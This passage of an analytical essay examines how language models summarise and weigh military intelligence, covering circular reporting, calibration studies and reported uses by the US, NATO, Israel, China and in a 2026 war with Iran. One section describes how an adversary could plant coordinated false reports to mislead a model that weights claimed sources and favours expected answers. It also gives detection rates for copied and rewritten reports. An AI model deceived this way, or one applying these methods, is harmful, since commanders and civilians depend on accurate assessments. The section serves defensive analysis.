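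In a system with retrieval, the question can bias the answer twice. The search looks for passages that resemble the colonel's question, so it finds reports that mention shells. The model, which tends to agree with him anyway, then writes its answer from those reports, so the answer repeats his hunch and cites references for it. The colonel knows that a junior officer might tell him what he wants to hear, but he may not expect this of the model. Asking the opposite question as well ("What suggests that there are no shells at the mill?") is an easy precaution, and it produces some of the alternatives that Directive 203 requires.

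### One report counted three times

Suppose that before any report arrives, the staff puts the chance that the enemy is stocking shells at the mill at 1 per cent. Then comes a report that is ten times likelier to appear if the claim is true than if it is false. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability, multiplies the odds by ten:

$$\frac{1}{99} \times 10 = \frac{10}{99}, \qquad \frac{10}{10+99} \approx 9\%.$$

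Now suppose that the same report also reaches the staff through an allied headquarters and a daily digest, and somebody counts three independent reports. The odds rise by a factor of ten three times:

$$\frac{1}{99} \times 10^3 = \frac{1000}{99}, \qquad \frac{1000}{1000+99} \approx 91\%.$$

The claim has gone from "very unlikely" to "very likely" in the terms of Directive 203, although nobody has learned anything new. Circular reporting can cause this even when every copy describes the original accurately.

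In *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026) tested whether models make this mistake. They invented people, made false claims about them, and presented the claims as reports from invented news outlets. The model had to answer true or false. The table gives the share of 80 false claims that each model accepted.

| Model | One report | Three copies | Three copies, with a note that they share one source | Three reports in different words |
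|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 | 6% | 71% | 74% | 34% |
| phi4 | 21% | 90% | 82% | 97% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 100% | 79% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 76% | 0% | 100% |

The two small models, Llama and phi4, treated copies of a report as confirmation despite the warning. Gemini 2.5 Pro overcorrected. It accepted 64 per cent of the false claims when given one report, but none when given three copies with the warning, although three copies are no weaker as evidence than one. Its rejections look cautious only because the claims were false. The models accepted true claims about invented people at nearly the same rates, since the reports were their only evidence.

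Forcing a choice between true and false exaggerates belief, so the group also allowed "unsure". With that option, Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best model in the test, accepted 11 per cent of the lies after one report and 59 per cent after three copies. It accepted all of them after three differently worded reports, although different wording does not prove that reports are independent.

*Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) is more favourable to the models, finding that most of them discount exact repetitions heavily. But intelligence reports seldom repeat each other exactly, because one agency shortens an intercept, another retranslates it, and a third adds a sentence of background.

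Telling a model to count each source once, to prevent double counting, can make its answers less accurate. In *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026) tested this instruction on recent models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, using puzzles whose correct probability they could calculate. Two sources gave three reports each, and each report was right 65 per cent of the time. When the errors in a source's three reports were independent, Opus and Sol followed the instruction almost perfectly, but their answers moved further from the correct probability because they discarded good evidence. A smaller model, Claude Haiku 5.5, also got worse in that case, but it improved when the reports were pure copies.

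Most military reports fall somewhere between these cases. Two linguists listening to the same recording of the call about the bread hear the same crackle, but they may mishear different words. The second opinion therefore adds some evidence, though less than a second intercept would. In one of Shao's intermediate settings, three agreeing reports from the same source were worth about 1.7 independent ones. Staff need to know how the reports are related to apply such a figure, which is why collation and source references matter so much.

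Asking several models doesn't solve this problem. *Judgement in the Age of Jev* (2026) cites an experiment by Kohli in which nine leading models from seven families judged how pairs of sentences were related, and together gave about as much information as two independent votes. The ratio may differ on other tasks, but models trained on much the same text will probably share blind spots there too.

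### Reports that the enemy wrote

An enemy can plant false reports to make a commander watch a mill while his guns are somewhere else. His operators can use the code word "bread" on a frequency he knows she monitors, a new account can post a video of lorries, and a villager can tell a patrol about noise at night. The reports differ in wording and seem to come from different kinds of source, and even a perfectly faithful summary will repeat them all. Deception staffs worked this way long before language models existed. An experienced linguist might wonder why the enemy still uses a code word that is months old, but a model probably won't raise the question unless asked.

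Some of the weaknesses measured above are particularly useful to a deceiver. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* finds that a model weights evidence by its claimed source, even when nothing authenticates the claim. It also finds that models more readily adopt a wrong answer from outside if they already found that answer plausible. Deception planners have long preferred to confirm what their opponent expects, and the same approach should work on a model.

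Software that looks for copies helps only in part. The detector that Metales and colleagues built linked 92 per cent of lightly edited reprints to their originals, but none of the 200 articles that each of three models had rewritten. A second detector, which compared names and other details, caught most rewrites. With both detectors filtering the evidence, phi4 accepted 9 per cent of lies spread by copies and 14 per cent of those spread by rewrites, compared with 57 to 67 per cent without the detectors. When the rewrites also contained invented details, it accepted 34 per cent. Sources that coordinate a lie without copying each other, as in a planned military deception, remain an unsolved problem.

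Fabricated pictures and voices add to the difficulty. In August 2026 Admiral Frank Bradley, head of US Special Operations Command, told a conference that his own staff had made fakes as pranks and that outsiders probably could not have spotted them, according to Defense One's *AI-enabled deception threatens future operations, raises chances of large conflict*. He also expected hostile AI agents to try to alter the military's own data. An unnamed American counter-intelligence official said that AI had "made deception scalable" and that every source would become increasingly suspect. These are opinions, not measurements, but the official's second point raises a separate danger. If staff grow so used to fakes that they dismiss the real video of lorries, the enemy can get his shells to the mill without having to deceive anyone about them.

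### Analysts are overconfident too

Defenders of the models reply that human analysts also overstate what they know, and the history of Directive 203 supports them. According to *ICs Struggle to Express*, an article published by the CIA, the Defense Intelligence Agency began putting percentages on its judgements in two of its main products in January 1976, when the White House and others were unhappy with the quality of intelligence. The October 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons programmes used confidence terms without explaining them. After the invasion that followed, a search for those weapons found none. According to the National Intelligence University (NIU), that estimate and the attacks of 11 September 2001 led Congress to demand in 2004 that agencies review how their products express uncertainty. The first version of Directive 203 followed in 2007. Shao and colleagues also cite studies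 which found that people, like the models, double-count evidence from a shared source.

A fair test therefore compares the models with real analysts, not with the directive. These tests directly compared the models' calibration with that of only one person, a volunteer who answered the *ConfidenceBench* questions with internet access and a minute for each. The volunteer scored 0.105, almost the same as the two best models, which scored 0.103.

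The volunteer and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had similar Brier scores, which depend on both how many answers are right and how well confidence matches correctness. The volunteer got 70.5 per cent of the answers right and Gemini got 82.7 per cent. If each had given that percentage as their confidence in every answer, they would have scored about 0.21 and 0.14. By judging which answers to doubt, the volunteer cut that score in half, while Gemini cut it by a little over a quarter. One person answering trivia cannot represent a profession, but on these figures the volunteer knew less than the model and was better at telling when an answer was wrong.

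An overconfident model can also mislead more headquarters than an overconfident analyst. The analyst misleads her own, and a colleague elsewhere who reads the same intercept may disagree. If fifty headquarters use the same model, it can draw the same wrong inference from that intercept in all of them, and the next staff up the chain may take their matching reports for confirmation.

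## 2024 to 2025: from trials to routine use

A model can repeat the same wrong inference across fifty headquarters only if they all use it, and military access to language models grew between 2023 and 2025. In the summer of 2023, the Pentagon was testing about five models in an exercise. By the end of 2025, it had opened a chatbot to roughly three million people, NATO's operational command had bought software that includes language models, and the head of an American intelligence agency had described products that "no human hands" had touched.

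Public sources document purchases much better than use, and contain very little about accuracy. A contract shows that the buyer intends to use a system. A named officer's account of what she did with it is better evidence of use, though she may be reluctant to criticise a tool her commander likes. Unnamed sources may speak more freely, but outsiders can't judge how much they saw. A seller's claims need support from an independent source.

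### A Marine unit in the Pacific

James O'Donnell's *Generative AI is learning to spy for the US military* (MIT Technology Review, April 2025) is one of the fullest accounts of ordinary use. He interviewed two officers from the 15th Marine Expeditionary Unit, a seaborne crisis force of about 2,500 people that spent much of 2024 in the Pacific. Captain Kristin Enzenauer used language models to translate and summarise foreign news, and Captain Will Lowdon used them to help write the daily and weekly intelligence reports for his commanders. The officers said the tool processed thousands of articles, reports, images and videos far faster than people could by hand.

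Vannevar Labs, a company founded by veterans of American intelligence, supplied the tool. In November 2024, the company had won a Pentagon contract worth up to $99 million. All the material was open-source intelligence, so a mistranslated article did less harm than a mistranslated intercept might have, and anyone who knew the language could look up the original.

DefenseScoop's *Marines use generative AI tech during long deployment to the Pacific* (2025), based on a call with the unit's officers that February, gives a narrower description of Enzenauer's task. The software filtered foreign media for mentions of the 15th Marine Expeditionary Unit and summarised them, so that commanders could see how other countries were reporting on their own force. She presented the result "probably biweekly", which in English can mean twice a week or every two weeks. (A model asked to turn her answer into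 a schedule would have to pick one.)

Major Victor Castro, a communications officer, described a second use that is closer to the file on the mill. The unit used a generative model to summarise the many situation reports it received, and he said such tools were available on both its unclassified and classified systems. DefenseScoop does not say which model the Marines used for this, or whether anybody compared its summaries with the reports.

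The officers said the main gain was speed. Lowdon told O'Donnell that the staff still had to validate the sources. That check catches a summary that misquotes an article or relies on a worthless website, but it can't reveal an article that the filter never passed on. A Chinese newspaper might translate the name of the unit's ship, the USS *Boxer*, or write only of "American marines", and a filter that missed such articles would leave the commanders with a tidy but incomplete picture of what people were saying about the unit.

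Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, made a broader objection in O'Donnell's article. She argued that if a model bases a conclusion on thousands of pieces of data, a person can't realistically go through them all to find out whether the conclusion is wrong. Reading 3,000 articles at three minutes each would take 150 hours, which would defeat the purpose of using the tool.

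But a staff can test a filter without rereading everything. A linguist could slip 20 articles known to be relevant into the stream and count how many reach the summary. If 19 do, the best estimate of recall is 95 per cent, though with so few articles the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 75 to almost 100 per cent. Even so, the test would take only an afternoon and would distinguish a decent filter from a bad one. It would not help with Khlaaf's harder case, in which the model draws a conclusion from all the articles together, such as that local opinion is turning against the exercise.

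The Marine Corps' leaders were unwilling to wait for such tests. In December 2024 Lieutenant General Melvin Carter, the deputy commandant for information, had told commanders to advocate generative AI "for their appropriate use cases" and to set up groups of specialists to assess the available tools. General Eric Smith, who commands the Corps, said his only concern was the security of the communications links. He described his Marines as "digital natives" who had grown up with an iPhone in their hands. That experience probably makes a chatbot easier to operate, but it is much less obvious that it helps anyone notice when a summary has replaced "possibly" with "is".

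### NATO buys Maven

On 25 March 2025 NATO's communications agency (NCIA) finalised its purchase of a version of the Maven Smart System for Allied Command Operations, which runs the alliance's military operations. NCIA's *NATO acquires AI-enabled warfighting system* (2025) announced the deal three weeks later. DefenseScoop reported that NATO named large language models among the system's applications and called the purchase one of the fastest in its history, taking six months from stating the requirement to acquiring the system.

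Six months is quick for an alliance with 32 members, but the purchase doesn't show how well Maven summarises or whether officers use its language models for intelligence reports. According to CSIS, generative AI is only one of six capabilities Palantir lists for Maven; others include managing targets and detecting objects in images. A headquarters could use Maven every day as a shared map without using it to summarise anything.

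NATO had installed the Maven Smart System at its supreme headquarters in Belgium and at a command in Brunssum in the Netherlands, but its officers said they were still learning it. Janes, a publisher of defence information, quoted Vice Admiral Morley as saying "We are at the foothills of understanding what it can do for us." He wanted the alliance to be careful about how it put data into the system and took data out. In August 2025, selected staff at NATO's Joint Warfare Centre in Norway, which directs the alliance's exercises, took a training course, according to the centre's *The Joint Warfare Centre Trains to Integrate Maven Smart System* (2025).

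That November the supreme headquarters held its first Maven hackathon. NCIA (2025) reports that the organisers chose five teams from 31 proposals and gave them one day of training, then three days to build working software. This is a quick way to find out what staff officers want. The announcement describes the aim as building "immediate capabilities", but software built in three days by newly trained people needs careful testing before anyone relies on it.

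Alliances are especially vulnerable to circular reporting. Two NATO members may pass on the same intercept in different words and each hide its origin to protect the source, which makes the duplicate nearly impossible for NATO to detect.

The American version of Maven spread faster. In May 2025 the Pentagon raised the ceiling on its contract from $480 million to $1.3 billion, and the system reportedly had more than 20,000 active users. The number of active users is a better measure of use than the number of accounts. In 2024, US Central Command reportedly had about 13,000 accounts, but only about 2,500 people logged in at least a few times a week.

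According to Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (2026), all the American combatant commands now use Maven to analyse intelligence and operations data, and the Pentagon's AI chief says it has replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems. Using one system instead of several saves staff a great deal of searching, but it also gives them fewer chances to catch a mistake by noticing that two systems disagree.

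### Four contracts and a chatbot for everyone

In June 2025 Anthropic announced Claude Gov, a set of models for American national security agencies that work on classified networks. The company said the models refused fewer requests involving classified material, understood intelligence documents better and were stronger in the languages and dialects these agencies need. These are the right things to improve, since an ordinary model trained to avoid discussing weapons might refuse to summarise a report about shells, or might leave the shells out. But these are the seller's own claims, and the announcement gave no error rates on intelligence documents.

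A month later the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office announced agreements with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each worth up to $200 million. The companies were to develop "agentic AI workflows", in which a model carries out a series of steps and uses other software instead of answering a single question. In intelligence work, a model might search for reports, translate them, compare them and draft a paragraph without anyone looking at the results between steps.

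The $800 million total was a ceiling, and Anthropic described its own agreement as a two-year prototype. The contracts therefore show what the Pentagon wanted to do in July 2025, but they are not evidence that any such program was reading intercepts that summer. Buying from four companies gave the Pentagon a chance to run different models on the same reports and see where their outputs differed.

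Most people in the armed forces encountered language models as general-purpose chatbots. On 9 December 2025 the Pentagon launched GenAI.mil, a website that gave its roughly three million military, civilian and contract staff access to a commercial chatbot, at first Google's Gemini. Captain Christopher Clark, the Marine Corps' AI lead, told DefenseScoop that it was "the first true enterprise solution" for Marines, meaning the first such tool for the whole service. This suggests that the 15th Marine Expeditionary Unit had been well ahead of most of the Corps in using language models.

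GenAI.mil handles sensitive but unclassified material, so staff may not use it for the intercept about the bread. They could use it to summarise foreign news, tidy a briefing or look up doctrine. It matters for classified work mainly because of the habits its users form. An officer who has found nothing wrong with a hundred chatbot summaries of regulations will probably trust a summary of patrol reports just as much, though patrol reports are harder to summarise.

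Training had begun in some places by then. Lindsey (2025), in *II MEF Advanced AI Command Course*, reports on a course for Marines at Camp Lejeune in North Carolina that month. It taught prompt engineering, or writing instructions for a model, with the aim of "creating an efficient workflow with AI tools". This is worth teaching because wording affects a model's answers. Officers also need to practise finding mistakes in summaries that read well, which learning to write prompts doesn't automatically teach.

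### "100 percent machine-generated"

On 3 June 2025 Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, then director of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, told a conference in Washington that his agency had begun putting a standard label on some of its products. The label reads "machine-generated GEOINT" (geospatial intelligence, which comes from imagery and maps) and means that the product is "100 percent machine-generated", Freedberg (2025) reported for Breaking Defense. Whitworth wanted combat commanders, the secretary of defense and the president to know this so that they could ask further questions.

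Later accounts have changed the wording of Whitworth's statement. Kritik Bakış's *The AI Doomsday Machine Is Closer to Reality Than You Think* (2025), a reprint of a Politico Magazine article from that September, says that in June Whitworth announced that Project Maven "will begin to transmit" machine-generated intelligence to commanders. At least one later account turned the month of the speech into a deadline of June 2026 for these products. In Freedberg's account, however, Whitworth spoke in the present tense about a label that the agency had "now adopted". The deadline is therefore a mistake, since by Whitworth's own account the products were already in circulation in June 2025.

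The later account also tied the announcement to language models, which Whitworth doesn't seem to have mentioned. The Politico article discusses them separately, a paragraph later, and attributes the plan to include them to Bill Vass, the chief technology officer of Booz Allen, a contractor that helped to develop Maven. Whitworth's agency analyses pictures, and the details he gave were about pictures, so his "machine-generated" products most likely came from image-recognition programs, possibly with some automatic text around them. Over three retellings, the date and the technology changed, and each version was stated with equal confidence.

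The label is more informative than the slogan. Whitworth said it contained a matrix showing whether a machine had done the dissemination or "the exploitation of the image itself", which means working out what the image shows. The distinction matters because a program that sends out an analyst's finding can send it late or to the wrong recipient, while a program that examines the image can get the finding itself wrong. An agency spokesperson told Freedberg that software fills in the label from information in the product. The agency would not release a picture of the label or its full wording, so the only evidence is the agency's own account, though its director spoke on the record.

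A similar matrix would suit written intelligence well. It could list the translation, the choice of reports, the summary and the final judgement, and mark which steps a machine had done. A commander who saw that a machine had translated the call about the bread would know to ask for a linguist. But the matrix would not include an error rate, so she would not know whether to expect one mistake in ten products or one in a thousand. The markings would also be lost if an officer copied a paragraph from the product into his own briefing.

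The Politico article quotes Whitworth as wanting to use the technology "for everything, not just targeting". But he also spoke of humility, and said a human might need to double-check the model when it is used for targeting, warning and the safety of navigation. Mistakes in these uses are the most likely to kill somebody, and staff have the least time to check for them.

A year later, his agency was still working out how to approve its image models. ISS Tracker's *NGA pushes AI adoption as demand grows for always-on intelligence* (2026) describes a campaign in which companies could submit models for a 90-day validation process. These models name objects and also follow one place over time, which helps analysts infer what people are doing there.

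Vass expected language models to take this further. He said the old system could report a platoon of tanks, and the new one would assess whether the platoon was carrying out a flanking manoeuvre and recommend a response. An analyst cannot check the purpose of a manoeuvre by looking at the picture, because it depends on what the enemy commander intends. Max Lamparth, one of the researchers who tested how consistently models advise in a crisis, made the same distinction, telling Politico that processing satellite images to look for tanks was "not a problem" but that strategic reasoning was a problem.

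### Israel's Arabic model

The best-documented case outside the United States is Israeli. In March 2025 the Guardian, +972 Magazine and the Hebrew-language site Local Call reported in a joint investigation that Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence service, had built a large language model from intercepted Palestinian phone calls and text messages. The reporters, Harry Davies and Yuval Abraham, had sources including former officials who knew about the project. They also found a 2024 public lecture in which Chaked Roger Joseph Sayedoff, a former military intelligence technologist, described an attempt to collect all the Arabic text the Israeli state had ever held.

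A named insider described the project in public and others confirmed it, so the evidence that it existed is quite strong. The evidence about its use is weaker, because the model was still in training in the second half of 2024 and the reporters could not find out whether the unit had put it into service. The Israeli military declined to discuss its tools in detail.

Training on intercepts makes sense because commercial models had learned mostly from written Arabic, while people on the phone speak dialects that differ from it and from one another. A model trained on millions of such calls is more likely to recognise slang, but the training does not show it which callers were lying or joking. The method also uses the private conversations of a whole population as training material, though most of those people are not suspected of anything, and it gives up the access controls that retrieval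 allows.

In April 2025, The New York Times published a rare account of a model's mistakes. It reported that Israeli intelligence had used a chatbot with an Arabic language model to gauge reactions across the Arab world after Israel killed Hezbollah's leader, Hassan Nasrallah, in September 2024. According to Israeli officers, the model sometimes failed to interpret recent slang and English words written in Arabic letters, so dialect specialists had to correct its work. For one kind of request, it returned photographs of pipes instead of guns. The officers still thought it sped up research considerably.

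These are anecdotes from unnamed officers, and nobody can compute an error rate from them. They are believable partly because the officers liked the tool whose faults they described. Misunderstood slang is the fault one would expect from the tests on other models. The remedy was to use human linguists, whose scarcity had presumably made the tool attractive.

Articles about this model often also discuss Lavender and the Gospel, two Israeli targeting systems that Abraham had described earlier for +972 Magazine. Lavender scores people on how closely they resemble known militants, and the Gospel recommends buildings to strike. Neither summarises reports, so what Abraham's sources said about errors in Lavender's lists is not evidence about the Arabic model. But an analyst could use a language model to look into someone a scoring system has flagged, and if both systems made mistakes, their outputs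 might seem to confirm each other.

### Ukraine, China, Russia and a claim about India

Ukraine has had more reason than almost any other country to automate the reading of intercepts, and it has good reason to keep its methods secret. In an early public example, Wired reported in April 2022 that the American company Primer had adapted its software to Russian radio traffic, much of which was unencrypted. One program cleaned up the sound, others transcribed and translated it, and another picked out remarks that seemed relevant to the fighting. Later systems perform almost exactly the same steps with large language models. The description of Primer's software came from the company, which gave no public figure for how many remarks the software missed or mistranslated.

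Many other accounts of Ukrainian battlefield AI are about images. Reuters reported in December 2024 that a Ukrainian system called OCHI had collected two million hours of drone video for training AI models, nearly three times the yearly amount that overwhelmed the Americans in 2017. This video would be useful for training models to recognise tanks, but not to read radio transcripts.

Most of the evidence on China comes from papers, patents and purchasing records. In November 2024 Reuters reported that Chinese researchers had built a model called ChatBIT from Llama 2, an older Meta model that anyone could download. Some of the researchers worked at institutes under the Academy of Military Science, the Chinese army's main research body. The researchers adapted the model with about 100,000 records of military dialogue and described it as suited to gathering and processing intelligence. They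 wrote that it outperformed some models that were roughly 90 per cent as capable as GPT-4, but did not explain how they measured performance or say whether any unit was using it.

The figure of 90 per cent would mean little even if it were explained, because a model can match GPT-4 on general questions and still leave out the linguist's note. Joelle Pineau, then Meta's head of AI research, said 100,000 records was a tiny amount compared with what most models are trained on. She had an interest in playing down a military use that Meta's licence prohibited, but her comparison was correct. A small set of records can still be enough to train an existing model in the format and vocabulary of a task.

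In *Artificial Eyes* (2025), Recorded Future, an American company that sells threat intelligence, concluded from patents and procurement records that the Chinese army had probably adapted both foreign and Chinese models for intelligence work. This inference is reasonable because the army has the money, engineers and motive to do so. But patent applications describe what inventors hope to build, and they rarely include data on how often the invention fails.

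Even less is public about Russia. Russian officials have promoted Svod, a system meant to combine satellite, drone and radio intelligence into one picture for commanders. Descriptions of it mention artificial intelligence only in general terms, which could mean image recognition, a language model or ordinary software labelled as AI. Russia's army has the same flood of intercepts and video as Ukraine's, and capable models are free to download, so it would be surprising if nobody in it were using one to translate or summarise. This is a low-confidence guess based on motive and opportunity.

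In the boldest claim from 2025, officials of Rhombus Power, the company behind the forecast of Russia's invasion, told Politico that they had given India critical help in calming its brief conflict with Pakistan that year. They said they had identified activity at Pakistani bases that somebody could have mistaken for preparations to use nuclear weapons. If true, this would be the strongest argument in this history for machine-assisted analysis, because the analysis would have prevented a mistake that human analysts might have made. But the claim comes only from the company that sells the product, the article quotes no Indian official in support, and it isn't clear how much of the work a language model did. Rhombus was also negotiating to provide early warning to Taiwan at the time.

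### Tasks and evidence

Almost every row of the following table has better evidence that somebody used or bought a system than evidence that it was accurate.

| Task | User | Date | Evidence of use | Evidence of accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translating, filtering and summarising foreign news | 15th Marine Expeditionary Unit | 2024 | Strong: named officers, in MIT Technology Review and DefenseScoop | No error rate; staff validated sources |
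| Summarising situation reports | 15th Marine Expeditionary Unit | 2024 | Good: one named officer | None given |
| Combining and analysing intelligence in Maven | NATO's Allied Command Operations | From 2025 | Strong for purchase and training, weak for summaries of reports | None given |
| Multi-step programs built on language models | Pentagon, with four companies | From July 2025 | Contracts for prototypes only | None given |
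| Unclassified staff work on GenAI.mil | US military, civilian and contract staff | From December 2025 | Strong: official launch and a named Marine officer | None given |
| Machine-generated products, probably from image recognition | National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency | By June 2025 | Good: the director on the record, but no public example | None given |
| Answering questions about Arabic messages and posts | Israeli military intelligence | 2024 | Fair: unnamed officers, and a named former insider on the training data | Anecdotes of misread slang and wrong pictures |
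| Transcribing and translating Russian radio | Primer; military users unconfirmed | 2022 | Weak: the company's own account | None given |
| Processing intelligence with ChatBIT | Chinese military researchers | 2024 | Good for the research, none for service in the field | The researchers' own undefined comparison |
| Summarising or translating intercepts | Russian forces | Unknown | Inference from motive and opportunity | None |
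| Interpreting activity at Pakistani bases | India, with Rhombus Power | 2025 | Weak: the company's own account, and the role of language models is unclear | One claimed success |

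## 2026: use in the war with Iran

In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the US secretary of defense, published an AI Acceleration Strategy to make the American armed forces "AI-first". According to Euronews, its purpose is to keep the country ahead of its rivals by removing barriers to AI and investing in selected projects. The strategy includes GenAI.mil, the chatbot website that the Pentagon had opened to about three million people a month earlier. Elke Schwarz, a political theorist at Queen Mary University of London, understood the strategy as bringing AI into every field, including harmful ones. The number of people with access does not show how reliable the chatbot is, for example how often its summaries leave out words such as "possibly".

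On 28 February American and Israeli forces attacked Iran. The Pentagon called its part of the war Operation Epic Fury. There is good evidence that language models read and summarised intelligence during the war. There is much weaker evidence that they picked targets, although within days headlines credited one with planning the strikes.

### What officials confirmed

In March US Central Command, which ran the American side of the war, confirmed that it was using "advanced AI tools" and stressed that humans made the final decisions about targets. The phrase could cover a program that finds lorries in satellite images, a language model that summarises intercepts, or both. Palantir gave a similar assurance about Maven, according to tportal's *Pentagon prelomio*, a Croatian article based on a Reuters report. The company said that its software does not decide to use lethal force and that people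 remain responsible for choosing and approving targets. Neither assurance covers the information those people read before deciding.

In September, Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said that Maven had helped American forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days (Harper 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). He called the result "magic on the battlefield". He credited Maven and unspecified "algorithms", so his remarks don't show what a language model contributed.

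### Grok in a lawsuit about gas turbines

The most specific official account came from an environmental lawsuit. The NAACP, an American civil rights organisation, had sued Elon Musk's company xAI for running gas turbines in Mississippi without permits. The turbines power the data centres behind xAI's language model, Grok. On 15 June the Justice Department asked the court to dismiss the case and filed a sworn statement by Stanley. According to Air Force Times, he wrote that a government version, the Grok Gov Model, "is deployed" in Maven to support "targeting, intelligence, readiness, and recruitment". The Decoder's *DOJ invokes national security to defend xAI's unpermitted gas turbines* reports that he also described Grok as one of four AI models supporting critical operations on secret and top-secret networks.

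Stanley's sworn statement is strong evidence that a language model was working inside Maven by June. He is a named official, and the Pentagon had ordered in March that his office take over responsibility for Maven. However, he did not explain how operators used Grok during combat.

The same statement mentions more than 2,000 munitions fired at 2,000 targets within 96 hours, and reports differed on whether Stanley had credited Maven or Grok with enabling the strikes. In AFP's report, published by L'Orient Today as *Elon Musk's Grok was used in strikes on Iran*, it was Maven. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre and Common Dreams carried versions in which it was Grok itself. The second reading is understandable, because Stanley called the strikes a testament to the efficiency that Grok made possible. But Maven also merges sensor data, draws maps and passes requests between headquarters,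 and could do all of that without Grok.

The dates also cast doubt on whether Grok played a large role in those first four days. Later in March, CBS News' *How the military is using AI in war* still described Claude as the only large-scale AI system that had been operational on the Pentagon's classified networks. In *US Federal Government And Anthropic*, Harris and Cho of the Congressional Research Service write that the Pentagon had agreed to use models from xAI, Google and six other companies on classified systems as of 1 May. Grok may therefore have joined Maven after those four days, or CBS may have been out of date. The government also had a reason to make Grok's role sound large, because it was telling a judge that shutting off the turbines would endanger national security.

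Stanley's one figure on language models was that Maven's users process nearly two billion tokens a day on the top-secret network. He put this at about 1.5 billion words, or up to six million pages. At 250 words a minute, 12,500 people would need eight hours to read that much.

The figure overstates how much intelligence the models read. It includes the models' answers as well as the text they receive, and a system with retrieval resends the same passages whenever a new question calls for them. If twenty officers ask about the mill, the intercept about the bread is counted twenty times. Even so, two billion tokens a day is far more than a few trial users would produce, so models were probably handling classified text routinely by June.

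### Claude in the press

Most public information about Claude's use in the war comes from unnamed sources. *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?* (Olson, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that Central Command used Claude for "intelligence assessments, target identification and simulating battle scenarios". The Decoder's *US military uses Anthropic's Claude for AI-driven strike planning in Iran war* relays a Washington Post account that links Claude to targeting less directly. According to that account, Claude was embedded in Maven, and "the system" suggested hundreds of targets, gave their coordinates and ranked them by importance. A source familiar with Claude's military capabilities told CBS News that Claude mainly sifted through large numbers of intelligence reports, summarised them and brought up relevant information, and that targeting remained human-driven.

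These accounts can all be true. Suppose an image-recognition program marks lorries beside the mill, ordinary software reads off the coordinates, and Claude condenses the five reports into a paragraph saying that the enemy is stocking shells there. An officer then adds the mill to the target list because of that paragraph. It would be true both that Claude summarised intelligence and that it helped identify a target. Saying that it "only" summarised would therefore understate its part in the decision to shell the mill.

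The evidence that Claude summarised intelligence is stronger than the evidence that it identified targets. AFP reported that the US government had to acknowledge in March that Claude was still in use for the war, and Anthropic has said that Claude does intelligence analysis for the department. The claim that Claude identified targets rests on the Journal's unnamed sources, and "identification" could mean anything from translating a place name to proposing a strike.

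Many articles repeated these claims but drew on few original reports. The Decoder took its account from the Post and the Guardian, and Olson took hers from the Journal. A reader who counted each article as a separate confirmation would be misled by circular reporting.

### What outside experts inferred

CBS News presented its experts' accounts as likely scenarios, because the Pentagon had not said exactly how it was using AI. Mark Montgomery, a retired admiral at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, thought AI was doing work that used to take days of analysis. He said the United States could fight the war without AI, though this would be "less desirable". Aaron McLean, a CBS analyst, said algorithms helped to build target files, assign weapons and assess damage. Neither attributed these tasks to a language model.

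Giorgos Verdi of the European Council on Foreign Relations expected Claude to have done "more mundane tasks", such as collecting or analysing satellite images. He called its use in Iran, and in the January raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, "seemingly very effective" because both operations met their objectives. But their success does not show that Claude was effective. A raid can succeed despite a bad summary, especially if the soldiers have other information, and nobody knows how the Maduro raid would have gone without Claude.

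Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute told Euronews that models are so flawed that they might not succeed in any military setting. Tests on news and trivia support her claim that models make mistakes, but they don't show how many mistakes Claude made in this war, or whether rushed analysts would have made fewer. Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security told the Post that AI lets the military prepare target files at machine speed, and that people need to check its output because it "gets it wrong". The tests and press reports support this more modest claim.

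### Which system did which task

The table separates claims about a language model from claims about Maven or about AI in general.

| Reported task | Source | Attributed to |
|---|---|---|
| Sifting and summarising intelligence reports | Unnamed source, in CBS News | Claude |
| Intelligence assessments, target identification and simulated battles | Wall Street Journal, cited by Olson | Claude |
| Suggesting targets, giving coordinates and ranking them | Washington Post, relayed by The Decoder | Maven, with Claude inside it |
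| Recommending weapons and evaluating the legal grounds for a strike | Guardian, relayed by The Decoder | Palantir's system |
| Supporting targeting, intelligence, readiness and recruitment | Stanley's sworn statement, in Air Force Times | Grok, inside Maven |
| Assessing damage | McLean, in CBS News | "AI algorithms" |

Assessing damage usually means comparing pictures taken before and after a strike, so it probably begins with image recognition. A language model could write up the result, but none of these sources reports that one did.

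The legal evaluation is harder to classify because the "automated reasoning" in the Guardian's account might be a fixed checklist or a language model that reads the rules and the target file. A checklist includes a question about civilians every time, and someone can inspect it in advance, whereas a language model might write a persuasive legal paragraph even if the report about the people working in the mill has been lost from the file.

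### Strikes carried out and targets that software could suggest

Several figures from the war look alike but measure different things.

| Figure | What it measures | Average per day |
|---|---|---|
| About 1,000 in the first 24 hours | Targets struck | 1,000 |
| 2,000 in 96 hours | Targets struck | 500 |
| About 5,000 in ten days | Targets struck | 500 |
| 13,000 in 38 days | Targets struck | 342 |
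| About 1,000 a day | Potential targets processed, by Montgomery's estimate | 1,000 |
| 1,000 an hour | Recommendations Maven can generate | 24,000 |

Montgomery added that the military was striking most of the potential targets, which would mean more than 500 strikes a day. That fits the first ten days but is well above the average for all 38 days. His figure is an informed outsider's estimate, and "processed" is a vague word. The term also appears in accounts of the first day. The Decoder reports that American forces struck roughly 1,000 targets in 24 hours, while *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system*, in Tom's Hardware, describes Maven as reportedly enabling the "processing" of 1,000.

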